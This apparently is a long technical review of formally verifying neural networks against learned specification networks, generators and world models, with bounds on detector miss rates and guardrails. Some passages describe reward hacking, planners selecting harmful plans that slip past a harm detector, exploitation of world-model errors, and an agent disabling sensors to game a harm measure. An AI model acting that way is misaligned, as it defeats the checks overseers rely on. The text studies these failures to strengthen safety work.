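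Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the traffic-sign images explains the difference. It may also arise because a rule of the form "if $g$ outputs yes, then ..." holds automatically when $g$ never outputs "yes". In the redness example, a detector that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ outputs zero for every $x$ up to 1, so every controller passes, even one with no brakes.

Training could easily produce a detector that always answers "no", because that answer is right for most pictures when the detector looks for one sign among many. A network with 15 hidden neurons and small colourless images may not have learned anything better. All 50 detectors would have to have failed this way, which makes it less likely, though they shared the same design and the same kind of data. The paper doesn't report checking for this failure, so the 50 proofs are weak evidence that the method can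 establish anything about traffic signs.

It would take little effort to check this by running each detector on labelled photographs of its sign, or by using the solver to find any input on which $g$ outputs "yes". A single example would rule out a completely empty proof, though it would not show that $g$ recognises real stop signs. It would be sensible to demand such an example with every result of this kind.

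### Who would supply the specification networks?

Xie and colleagues suggest three sources of specification networks. Developers could train one themselves, though it is crucial that they train it on different data from $f$. Researchers and companies could share them in public repositories, as they already share datasets, and Xie and colleagues have put their own online. Or regulators could publish reference networks, perhaps through certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV.

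Under the regulatory option, $g$ would be an official detector, and a carmaker would have to prove that its controller brakes whenever $g$ reports a stop sign. This would stop carmakers from choosing a lenient detector, or one that never outputs "yes", and hold them all to the same standard. It would also give every certified car the same blind spots, so the regulator's network would need much more scrutiny than a private one.

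### Generators that define realistic inputs

A detector is only one kind of specification oracle. Another is a *generator*, which produces pictures instead of judging them. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use one to define changes such as fog, for which nobody has a simple formula. Their generator $G$ takes a picture $\bar{x}$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and returns an altered picture, with more or less fog depending on $z$. In simplified form, the property is

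$$\|z\| \le \delta\ \rightarrow\ f(G(\bar{x}, z)) = \bar{y},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the correct label. The generator feeds straight into the classifier, so a verifier can treat the pair as one network whose only free input is $z$.

The results depended heavily on the type of change. Of 100 digits that a classifier had labelled correctly, the verifier proved robustness to brightness changes for 99 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 96 at $\delta = 0.2$. For shear, which slants the digit, the figures were 76 and 4.

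Many generators end in S-shaped activation functions, which can't be split into "off" and "on". Wu and colleagues enclose each curve in a region with straight edges. The region is a sound overapproximation, so a proof for the region also holds for the curve. If the solver finds a counterexample that lies in the region but not on the curve, the method tightens the region around that point and tries again.

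A generator always produces some picture, so a property of this form can't hold just because there are no inputs to check. But it covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator, and point out that failed proofs help to improve the generator. If a counterexample is an unrealistic picture, it shows a flaw in the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this advice and suggests collecting more training data for the regions where the generator fails.

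Later work has used generators in other ways. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a driving controller to a decoder, a network that turns a few numbers into a camera image, so the proof covers regions of those numbers instead of regions of pixels. In the 2026 work on semantic communication, the generator models an attacker who adds noise to a signal, and a hand-written constraint limits the noise's power. That division seems good because people can use the definition of power from physics, which has no definition of cleverly chosen noise.

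### Vision-language models that define concepts

Training a separate detector for every concept would be laborious. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that scores how well a caption fits a picture. The properties it specifies compare the scores of different concepts. For example, if a classifier labels a picture "truck", then "wheels" must score higher than "ears".

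CLIP's image network is too large to include in the proof. The researchers therefore fitted a linear map from the classifier's internal representation of a picture (a list of 512 numbers) to CLIP's. They then had to verify only the classifier's final layer, which took a few seconds per property.

The drawback of this shortcut is that CLIP no longer receives the picture, only what the classifier has extracted from it. In one case the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP identified the plane correctly from the photograph, but classified it as a ship from the mapped representation. An oracle that inherits the mistakes of the network under verification cannot reliably catch them. Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts, which they validate statistically on test images. For trucks, most comparisons came out as expected,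 but those involving the concept "text" were less reliable.

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) checks a vision-language model's reasoning but takes its perception as given. The model writes a report on a medical image, with a list of findings and a diagnosis. Software translates the findings into logic, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a set of clinical rules. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from published guidelines, and clinicians corrected them. The check can catch a diagnosis that the findings don't support. But if the model overlooks a tumour, a diagnosis of no disease may still follow from the findings it reported, and the check would then miss the error.

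### How large can the networks be?

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, allowed only one network per query, so researchers merged their networks into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that merging stops solvers from reusing results about one copy of a network for another. The new version accepts several networks per query, so $f$ and $g$ can stay separate.

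The new version also addresses the less obvious problem of rounding. Many solvers treat networks as functions of exact real numbers, but computers run them with rounded numbers, so a proof may fail for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues still allow such proofs, but only if the person who writes the query explicitly permits them.

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This table gives the best score by any single tool on each of six sets of tasks. The first three sets involve joined networks.

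| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of road scenes + network that estimates distance | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Generator of slanted digits + classifier | 0.3–0.9 million | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Generator of runway views + controller for a taxiing aircraft | 0.2 million | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| VGG16, a classifier of photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
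| Small vision transformers | about 0.07 million | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The largest of these networks have thousands of times as many parameters as any that Xie and colleagues used, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The road-scene networks have only five inputs: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. Each task is to check whether the second network's estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator when all five inputs are confined to small ranges. The VGG16 tasks concern small changes to particular photographs. A stop-sign rule for every possible picture would be much harder to verify than either, so generators help with scale as well as realism.

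No tool proved any of the traffic-sign tasks, which tested robustness on single images of at most 64×64 pixels. The traffic-sign networks were unusual because most of their weights were restricted to +1 or −1, so the result may not carry over to ordinary detectors. The transformers were deliberately shallow and narrow, and far smaller than the models people use.

The claimed proofs also depend on the verifiers being correct. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable test for the answer "no counterexample exists". In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT, which reported all 200 transformer proofs when the next best tool reported 123, gave ten such answers on other tasks. Vibecheck, the overall runner-up, gave none, although its developers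 had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require tools to produce proofs of their positive results that a separate checker could examine.

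## Why does a learned specification need checking of its own?

The stop-sign proof covers only pictures for which the detector $g$ outputs "yes", so the assurance it gives that the controller $f$ will brake at real signs depends on how often $g$ is wrong.

### What the proof is worth on the road

Suppose the proof is correct and the car still fails to brake at a real sign. Then $g$ must have output "no" for that picture, since otherwise $f$ would have braked. Every failure at a sign is therefore also a miss by $g$, so

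$$P(\text{sign present and } f \text{ does not brake}) \le P(\text{sign present}) \times m.$$

Here $m$ is the *miss rate* of $g$, the share of pictures containing a sign for which it outputs "no".

If one frame in a hundred shows a stop sign and $g$ misses one in a thousand of those, the chance of a failure is at most $0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$ per frame. A camera that takes ten frames a second takes 36,000 an hour, so on average the car fails to brake in at most 0.36 frames an hour, or 36 frames in a hundred hours. How much that matters depends on how the misses cluster. The 36 frames could be isolated misses of a tenth of a second each, which would hardly matter, or they could all be of a single sign that $g$ misses for 3.6 seconds, long enough for the car to drive straight past it.

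The formula also shows that a proof can be empty. If the detector $g$ never outputs "yes", its miss rate is 1, and the bound allows the car to ignore every sign it meets. The miss rate falls to 0 if $g$ always outputs "yes", but then only a car that brakes constantly can satisfy the rule. With a detector between these extremes, $f$ must still brake at the false alarms of $g$ to pass verification. If $g$ mistakes a red van for a stop sign, a controller that sensibly drives on will fail.

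The miss rate $m$ has to be estimated from tests, because proving it would require a definition of a stop sign. Suppose testers run the detector $g$ on $N$ independently chosen pictures of stop signs and it misses none. A detector with miss rate $m$ has a $(1-m)^N$ chance of doing this. That chance falls to 5% when $m$ is about $3/N$, so the testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about $3/N$. Supporting a miss rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 pictures, and one in a million takes about three million. The pictures also have to resemble what the car will encounter, and ten frames of the same sign count for little more than one. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software.

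For one controller tested once, the proof doesn't improve the bound. Engineers could have run $f$ itself on the same 3,000 pictures, and if it braked every time, they would have the same bound of one in a thousand without a detector or a proof. The direct test may even measure $f$ more fairly, because $f$ can brake at signs that $g$ misses.

A fixed detector can still save a lot of work. Carmakers often revise their controllers, and without the detector they would have to test each revision, preferably on new pictures so that nobody tunes the controller to the old ones. With the detector, they only have to redo the proof. If a regulator publishes the detector, all carmakers can rely on the same test of it, and outsiders can look for signs it misses. The detector also has a simpler task than the controller, so testers need to know only whether a picture contains a sign, not how a good driver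 would respond to the whole scene.

The proof also covers pictures that nobody tested, as long as $g$ recognises the sign in them. Anyone who puts stickers on a sign to trick the car has to fool $g$ as well as $f$. But if the signs change, or the car moves to a country with different ones, the old miss rate no longer applies, and the proof can't be used to detect this.

### Where could the regress end?

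Improving on tests would require a proof about $g$, and that proof needs its own specification. Suppose a third network $h$ supplies it, and a verifier proves that $g$ outputs "yes" whenever $h$ does. The car can then fail at a sign only if $h$ misses it, so the miss rate of $h$ could replace $m$ in the bound. But the proof also implies that $h$ misses every sign that $g$ misses, so the miss rate of $h$ is at least as high as that of $g$, and the extra proof cannot tighten the bound. Adding $h$ is worthwhile only if $h$ is easier to test or inspect than $g$.

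People could respond to the regress of specifications in three ways. They could keep adding networks forever, have networks check one another, or stop at something they accept on other grounds, such as photographs that people have labelled. Adding networks forever doesn't help, because the bound always depends on the newest one, which has not itself been checked.

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a similar regress for verifiers. We can trust a proof only as far as we trust the verifier that checked it, and that verifier needs checking too. More checking raises our confidence but never makes it complete. Yampolskiy lists several kinds of verifier that might end the chain. Mathematicians can check one another as a community. A "self-verifier" confirms its own correctness, though it might do so because of an error. An "axiomatically correct" verifier is accepted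 without justification, as an axiom is. Yampolskiy observes that in practice the chain usually ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify either.

Yampolskiy is too quick to conclude from this that AI is unverifiable and so potentially unsafe. The same argument applies to a proof that two and two make four, and it doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of error from an even chance. The regress is fairly harmless for proof checkers, because each checker can be far simpler than the work it checks, as with Harder's sorting networks. In the regress of specifications, there is no reason to expect each network to be simpler than the last, because a network that defines "stop sign" for $g$ does the same task as $g$.

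*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) develops Yampolskiy's regress formally for AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has some property of interest. It concludes that the last supervisor in any finite chain is always uncertified. This limits a fully general supervisor, but the difficulty with stop signs comes from the lack of a readable formula that means "stop sign". Xie and colleagues note that their formulas belong to a class for which a solver can always find the answer, given enough time. Even unlimited computing power would not supply the missing formula.

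### Can networks vouch for one another?

Suppose engineers train two detectors and require the car to brake when either outputs "yes". The car can then fail at a sign only when both detectors miss it. If each misses one sign in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both miss the same sign one time in a million. The bound in the example would then fall from 0.36 frames an hour to 0.00036.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components. Their examples are a car that detects objects by camera, radar and laser, and a group of models that screen inputs for malicious content. They state that the failures must be independent, and the bound depends heavily on this condition. If half the signs that defeat one detector also defeat the other, the bound falls only to 0.18 frames an hour.

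Xie and colleagues recommend training $f$ and $g$ on different data, with different architectures and training settings. The bound holds without these precautions, but a controller $f$ whose weaknesses differ from those of $g$ may still brake when $g$ misses a sign. If a developer instead defined $g$ to output "yes" exactly when $f$ brakes, the proof would be trivial, and the miss rate of $g$ would be the failure rate of $f$.

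Software engineers have long asked whether programs developed separately fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of whether such programs fail independently, using 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

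The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But they failed together far too often, with as many as eight wrong on the same input. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student overlooked one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the written specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

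In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. The expected figure for 1986 and the breakdown by language come from Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which reanalyses both experiments. The table shows the number of test cases, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed.

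| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, 2026, all languages | 115 | 429 |
| AI agents, Pascal only | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python only | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust only | 6 | 424 |

There were only 429 such cases in all, so the programs in the three languages must have failed together on almost exactly the same inputs. Changing the language did very little to vary the mistakes. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

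Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, whereas a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million cases. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates would therefore have underestimated the average trio's failure rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

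Studies of language models find the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

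*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the single model, because a user would have to know in advance which model was best. Still, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

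None of these studies concerns stop-sign detectors, and language models may be unusually alike because they learn from much of the same text. I expect the figures to differ for camera networks, but a sign behind a branch at dusk is hard to detect for any network that has only the camera image. Radar or laser sensors should help more than a second camera network because they fail under different conditions. Even physical redundancy can fail, however, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

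Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade others, which is close to what a specification network does. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A detector used as a specification has both faults, since it passes a controller that shares its blind spots and rejects one that correctly ignores its false alarms.

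Engineers could avoid assuming independence by testing two detectors as a pair and counting the signs that both miss. But the limit of $3/N$ applies to the pair as well, so showing that they jointly miss fewer than one sign in a million still takes about three million pictures. The second detector may make the system safer, but it doesn't make a very low miss rate easier to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli argue that, for software in general, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

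### How can a system follow the rules with the wrong concepts?

So far, $g$ has learned from pictures that people labelled as containing a stop sign or not. Labelling every concept is expensive, so many *neuro-symbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, learn the concepts from examples of correct decisions instead. A network identifies concepts in a picture, and fixed rules turn them into a decision. Training rewards correct decisions without checking the concepts.

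*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the car's network reports "red light" whenever it sees either, the car still stops every time it should, so its decisions provide no training signal to correct the mistake. But if engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. The paper calls this a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning that the decisions are accurate and obey the rules, but the concepts do not mean what their names suggest.

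A smaller example shows how many shortcuts a rule can allow. The rule outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The inputs 00 and 11 give the same output, as do 01 and 10, so a network that looks at both bits together can read each of the four inputs in two ways without changing the output. That gives $2^4 = 16$ possible readings, and 15 of them are wrong. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only wrong reading left is the one that swaps 0 and 1.

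More data of the same kind does not help, because the wrong readings give correct outputs on every example. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem about networks flexible enough to learn any mapping. Unless each decision is compatible with only one combination of concepts, some such network makes no errors in its decisions but has unlimited error on the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective, meaning that a network that learns one has fully met that objective.

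This matters for verification because a specification might use such a network's "pedestrian" output. If the network classifies all pedestrians as red lights, that output is never "yes", and every controller satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". Marconato and colleagues list neuro-symbolic verification among the applications that shortcuts undermine.

Training can also produce an empty specification more directly. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always outputting "not P", particularly when the rules provide most of the training signal. If $f$ and $g$ were trained together to satisfy the stop-sign rule, the easiest solution might be a detector that never outputs "yes". Developers should therefore train and test $g$ first, then keep it fixed while training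 $f$.

Shortcuts are easier to prevent than to find afterwards. Engineers can add rules that distinguish the concepts, restrict what the network can look at, or label some of the concepts directly. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a procedure that adds constraints until only the intended reading is left. They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Direct labels are the most straightforward remedy, but the learning method was supposed to avoid the expense of labelling. The stop-sign detector has such labels, so it need not have this problem, which is more likely for concepts such as "dangerous situation", where examples of good decisions are easier to collect than agreed labels.

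### Can data determine what people want?

For broader goals, developers often learn a *reward function*, which gives each action or outcome a score. They might infer it from what people do or from which of two outcomes people prefer. A specification could then require an AI system to keep its score above some level. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that many reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data.

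Behaviour is especially ambiguous evidence of what people want. A driver who speeds past a school may care more about arriving on time than about the children, or may care a great deal about them and underestimate the danger. A reward function that gives every action the same score also fits the driver's behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a result that observation alone cannot uniquely separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this, so somebody has to add assumptions about which goals to attribute to people.

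The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that finding the true reward function is unnecessary if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. Comparisons can also be much more informative than behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who see everything relevant and compare whole sequences of events, making errors that follow a known pattern. With unlimited data, their choices determine the total score of each sequence up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour.

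That constant can still cause trouble. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of tasks that can end early. Suppose people compare ten-second clips of driving. Adding one point per second raises every clip's score by ten, so no preference changes. But over a whole trip, the car can then earn more points by arriving later.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, but I think it is still a problem for a safety guarantee. A guarantee needs a threshold, such as "the score never falls below zero", and the constant changes which behaviours pass. Comparisons can show that one plan is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. To set the threshold, people need some other kind of evidence, such as direct judgements that particular outcomes are unacceptable.

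### What happens when a system optimises against the specification?

Goodhart's law applies to learned reward functions too, and researchers have measured its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained a language model to score well on a learned approximation of it. As the language model moved further from its starting point, its score from the fixed model rose and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar deterioration in methods that do not train a separate reward model.

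*Better Call Reward* (2026) studies legal reasoning models trained with a reward that depended on surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 evaluations, this training reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The researchers designed the training reward to show this effect, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such complete failures are, but it does show that a training score can rise steadily without real progress.

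Optimisation also makes the miss-rate calculation unreliable. For a car that looks for stop signs, a miss rate from ordinary roads is a reasonable guide because the car mostly doesn't choose which signs it meets. A planner, however, selects among the plans that a harm detector accepts. Suppose the detector misses one harmful plan in a thousand, and the planner considers 10,000 harmful plans that would serve its goal better than any harmless one. About ten will pass, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring accepted plan will pick one of them. The system therefore chooses a harmful plan almost every time, even though the detector is 99.9% accurate on harmful plans.

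Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing this pressure by writing specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once it has done so, it gains nothing by pushing the score higher. That helps when the specification is the only thing the system optimises, but much less when the system has another goal that the specification blocks, because the other goal still rewards it for finding plans that the detector wrongly accepts. Testers would therefore need to measure the detector's miss rate on plans that a strong optimiser has selected to get past it. A more capable planner might still find mistakes that the testers' optimiser did not.

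## Can a safety bound survive errors in a learned world model?

A proof about a car's controller holds only relative to the world model, and a learned world model will sometimes be wrong. The proof may still be worth something if the errors are rare enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound in a footnote. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and that a policy provably meets its specification over $n$ steps relative to the model. In the real world, the policy should then meet the specification with probability at least

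$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

The proof applies for as long as the model stays right. The model is right for the first $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, assuming the error rate at each step is at most $\epsilon$ whatever happened earlier. Without that assumption, the bound is $1-n\epsilon$, which is almost the same when $n\epsilon$ is small.

Over 10,000 steps, an error rate of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 0.37, and an error rate of 0.000001 gives about 0.99. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in 17 minutes. Even at the lower error rate, the bound falls to 0.96 over an hour of driving and to 0.75 over eight hours.

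The bound is pessimistic because it counts every error as a failure. Most errors do no harm, for example when the model predicts that the car behind will change lanes and the car stays in its lane. So a bound of 0.37 means only that the proof can't rule out a probable crash.

### Where does the error rate come from?

It is not obvious what counts as an error in a model that predicts probabilities. If the model gives a pedestrian a 30% chance of crossing and she crosses, the model may still be right. One solution is to measure error as the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such difference for any set of next states, in any state the policy can reach. If the chance of failure over $n$ steps is at most $p$ in the model, the real chance is at most $p + 1 - (1-\epsilon)^n$.

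Nobody knows the true probabilities, so $\epsilon$ has to be estimated from data. As with the stop-sign detector, supporting an error rate of one in a million takes about three million steps without an error. Checking the probabilities a model assigns takes even more data, because similar situations have to recur many times.

The steps must also resemble those the verified policy will encounter. The best way to collect them is to run that policy, but then it has to run for millions of steps before anyone has shown it is safe.

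### What if a planner seeks out the model's mistakes?

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data don't include the forklifts that drive there. If the shortcut accounts for one in a million steps in the data, the model could be wrong about it every time and still have a measured error rate of one in a million. But a planner that prefers short routes will take the shortcut on every delivery, so the measured error rate, like the harm detector's miss rate, provides almost no information about safety.

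In *model exploitation*, as *RENEW* (2026) defines it, a policy optimising inside a learned model finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to achieve high scores that don't carry over to the real environment. Making the model more accurate on average is not enough to prevent this, because, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows, a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order.

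*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. One world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search could not fix this error, so the researchers ran the planner, collected its failures and trained the model on them. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this world model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. It is still unknown when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again.

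A planner does not always exploit its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. It attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps its planner close to familiar actions, because implausible ones lead to prediction errors that the planner can exploit. Such precautions probably help a lot in practice, but they don't give a value for $\epsilon$. A guarantee needs an error rate that holds wherever the planner goes, or a proof that doesn't depend on one.

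### Allowing for everything that might happen

A sound overapproximation needs no error rate. Suppose a heater warms a tank that must never exceed 50 degrees, and a controller reads the temperature $x$ once a minute. With the heater on, the temperature rises by between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. With the heater off, it falls by between 0 and 2. The model gives these ranges and no probabilities within them:

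$$\text{on: } x_{t+1} \in [x_t + 1,\ x_t + 3] \qquad \text{off: } x_{t+1} \in [x_t - 2,\ x_t]$$

If the controller turns the heater on only at 47 degrees or below, a tank that starts at 50 degrees or less can never exceed 50. With the heater on, the next reading is at most $47 + 3 = 50$, and with it off, the temperature doesn't rise. The same argument applies every minute, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of minutes $n$ grows.

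A model that predicts a rise of exactly 2 degrees might be closer to the truth on average. But it would allow heating at 48 degrees, and a real rise of 3 would take the tank to 51. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, uses a similar example to argue that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim "the temperature will stay below 50" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature.

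Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness for models that describe the world in simpler terms than physics does. Such a model is sound if, whenever one real state evolves into another, the model allows its description of the first state to evolve into its description of the second.

These ranges express *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty with no known odds. A model can combine it with ordinary probability. Suppose the heater's switch sometimes sticks, and engineers know only that the chance is at most 0.001 a minute. The verifier uses the worst value, 0.001, which gives at most a 6% chance of sticking within an hour.

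This approach still works when a planner seeks out conditions in which the tank heats by 3 degrees, because the proof already assumes those conditions.

A safety bound that allows for errors in the world model makes a system more cautious, as with the car that has to crawl past every pedestrian. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a similarly cautious test to show that a virus can't infect people. The test checks every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejects the virus if any pair could let it in. The paper accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

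We still have to trust that the model allows everything that can happen. For the tank, an engineer can calculate the largest possible temperature rise from the heater's power and the amount of water. Data alone can't establish that maximum, since 10,000 readings with no rise above 3 degrees don't exclude a rise of 4. The virus check has the same weakness if a learned model predicts which proteins interact, because a single missed interaction would make the check unsound.

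The ranges also hold only under certain conditions. For example, a half-empty tank heats faster than a full one. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification should also require the system to stay in conditions where the theory is known to be accurate, which here would mean keeping the tank full.

### Keeping the theories that predict harm

When nobody can work out safe ranges, a system can evaluate an action under many theories of the world and give weight to those that predict harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a *guardrail*, a component that blocks a proposed action if the risk of harm is too high.

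Suppose three theories remain after the system has seen some data:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 4%, but if C is true, the real risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is plausible enough. They exclude the rest because, with enough theories, one will predict disaster from almost anything. To decide which theories to keep, they rank them by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 excludes C and gives an estimated risk of 2%, while setting it to 0.04 keeps C and gives an estimate of 60%.

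Let $P(\tau^*)$ be the probability the system assigned to the true theory before seeing any data. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guardrail never underestimates the true risk of any action.

The proof relies on the true theory generating the data, which makes strong evidence against it unlikely. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that low, it stays above $\alpha$. Since the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always passes the test.

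This result covers data shaped by the agent's own choices and any action a planner proposes. The confidence $1-\delta$ applies to the whole future at once, so it doesn't shrink with each step.

But the bound depends heavily on the starting probability of the true theory. If that probability is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below one in a hundred million. The guardrail then has to take into account theories that are almost certainly false, and some of them will predict harm from harmless actions.

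The guarantee fails if the true theory has zero prior probability. With independent data, the posterior would then settle on the theories that best predict the observations, but those theories may still be wrong about harm. For example, a theory could predict everyday traffic better than any other and still badly underestimate the chance of a rare kind of crash.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn rewards. The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each guardrail.

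At low values of $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while at high values it blocked little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so 99% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00001. The guarantee therefore applies only where the guardrail is very restrictive. This was a favourable case, because the true theory was certain to be among those considered and the computer could calculate every posterior.

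The experiment also shows that accurate risk estimates are not enough to keep the agent safe. One guardrail used the true theory, but the agent still died often when the guardrail permitted a 10% risk of death at each step. The permitted risk compounds over time, as $\epsilon$ does, so 25 steps at 10% each carry a 93% chance of death.

Learning what counts as harm is a further problem. One theory may define harm as the harmful event itself, and another as the sensors' record of it. While the sensors work, both theories predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. If an agent disables the sensors, the data will favour the second theory. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ low enough that both theories will probably remain under consideration until the first failure. The agent can then avoid tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

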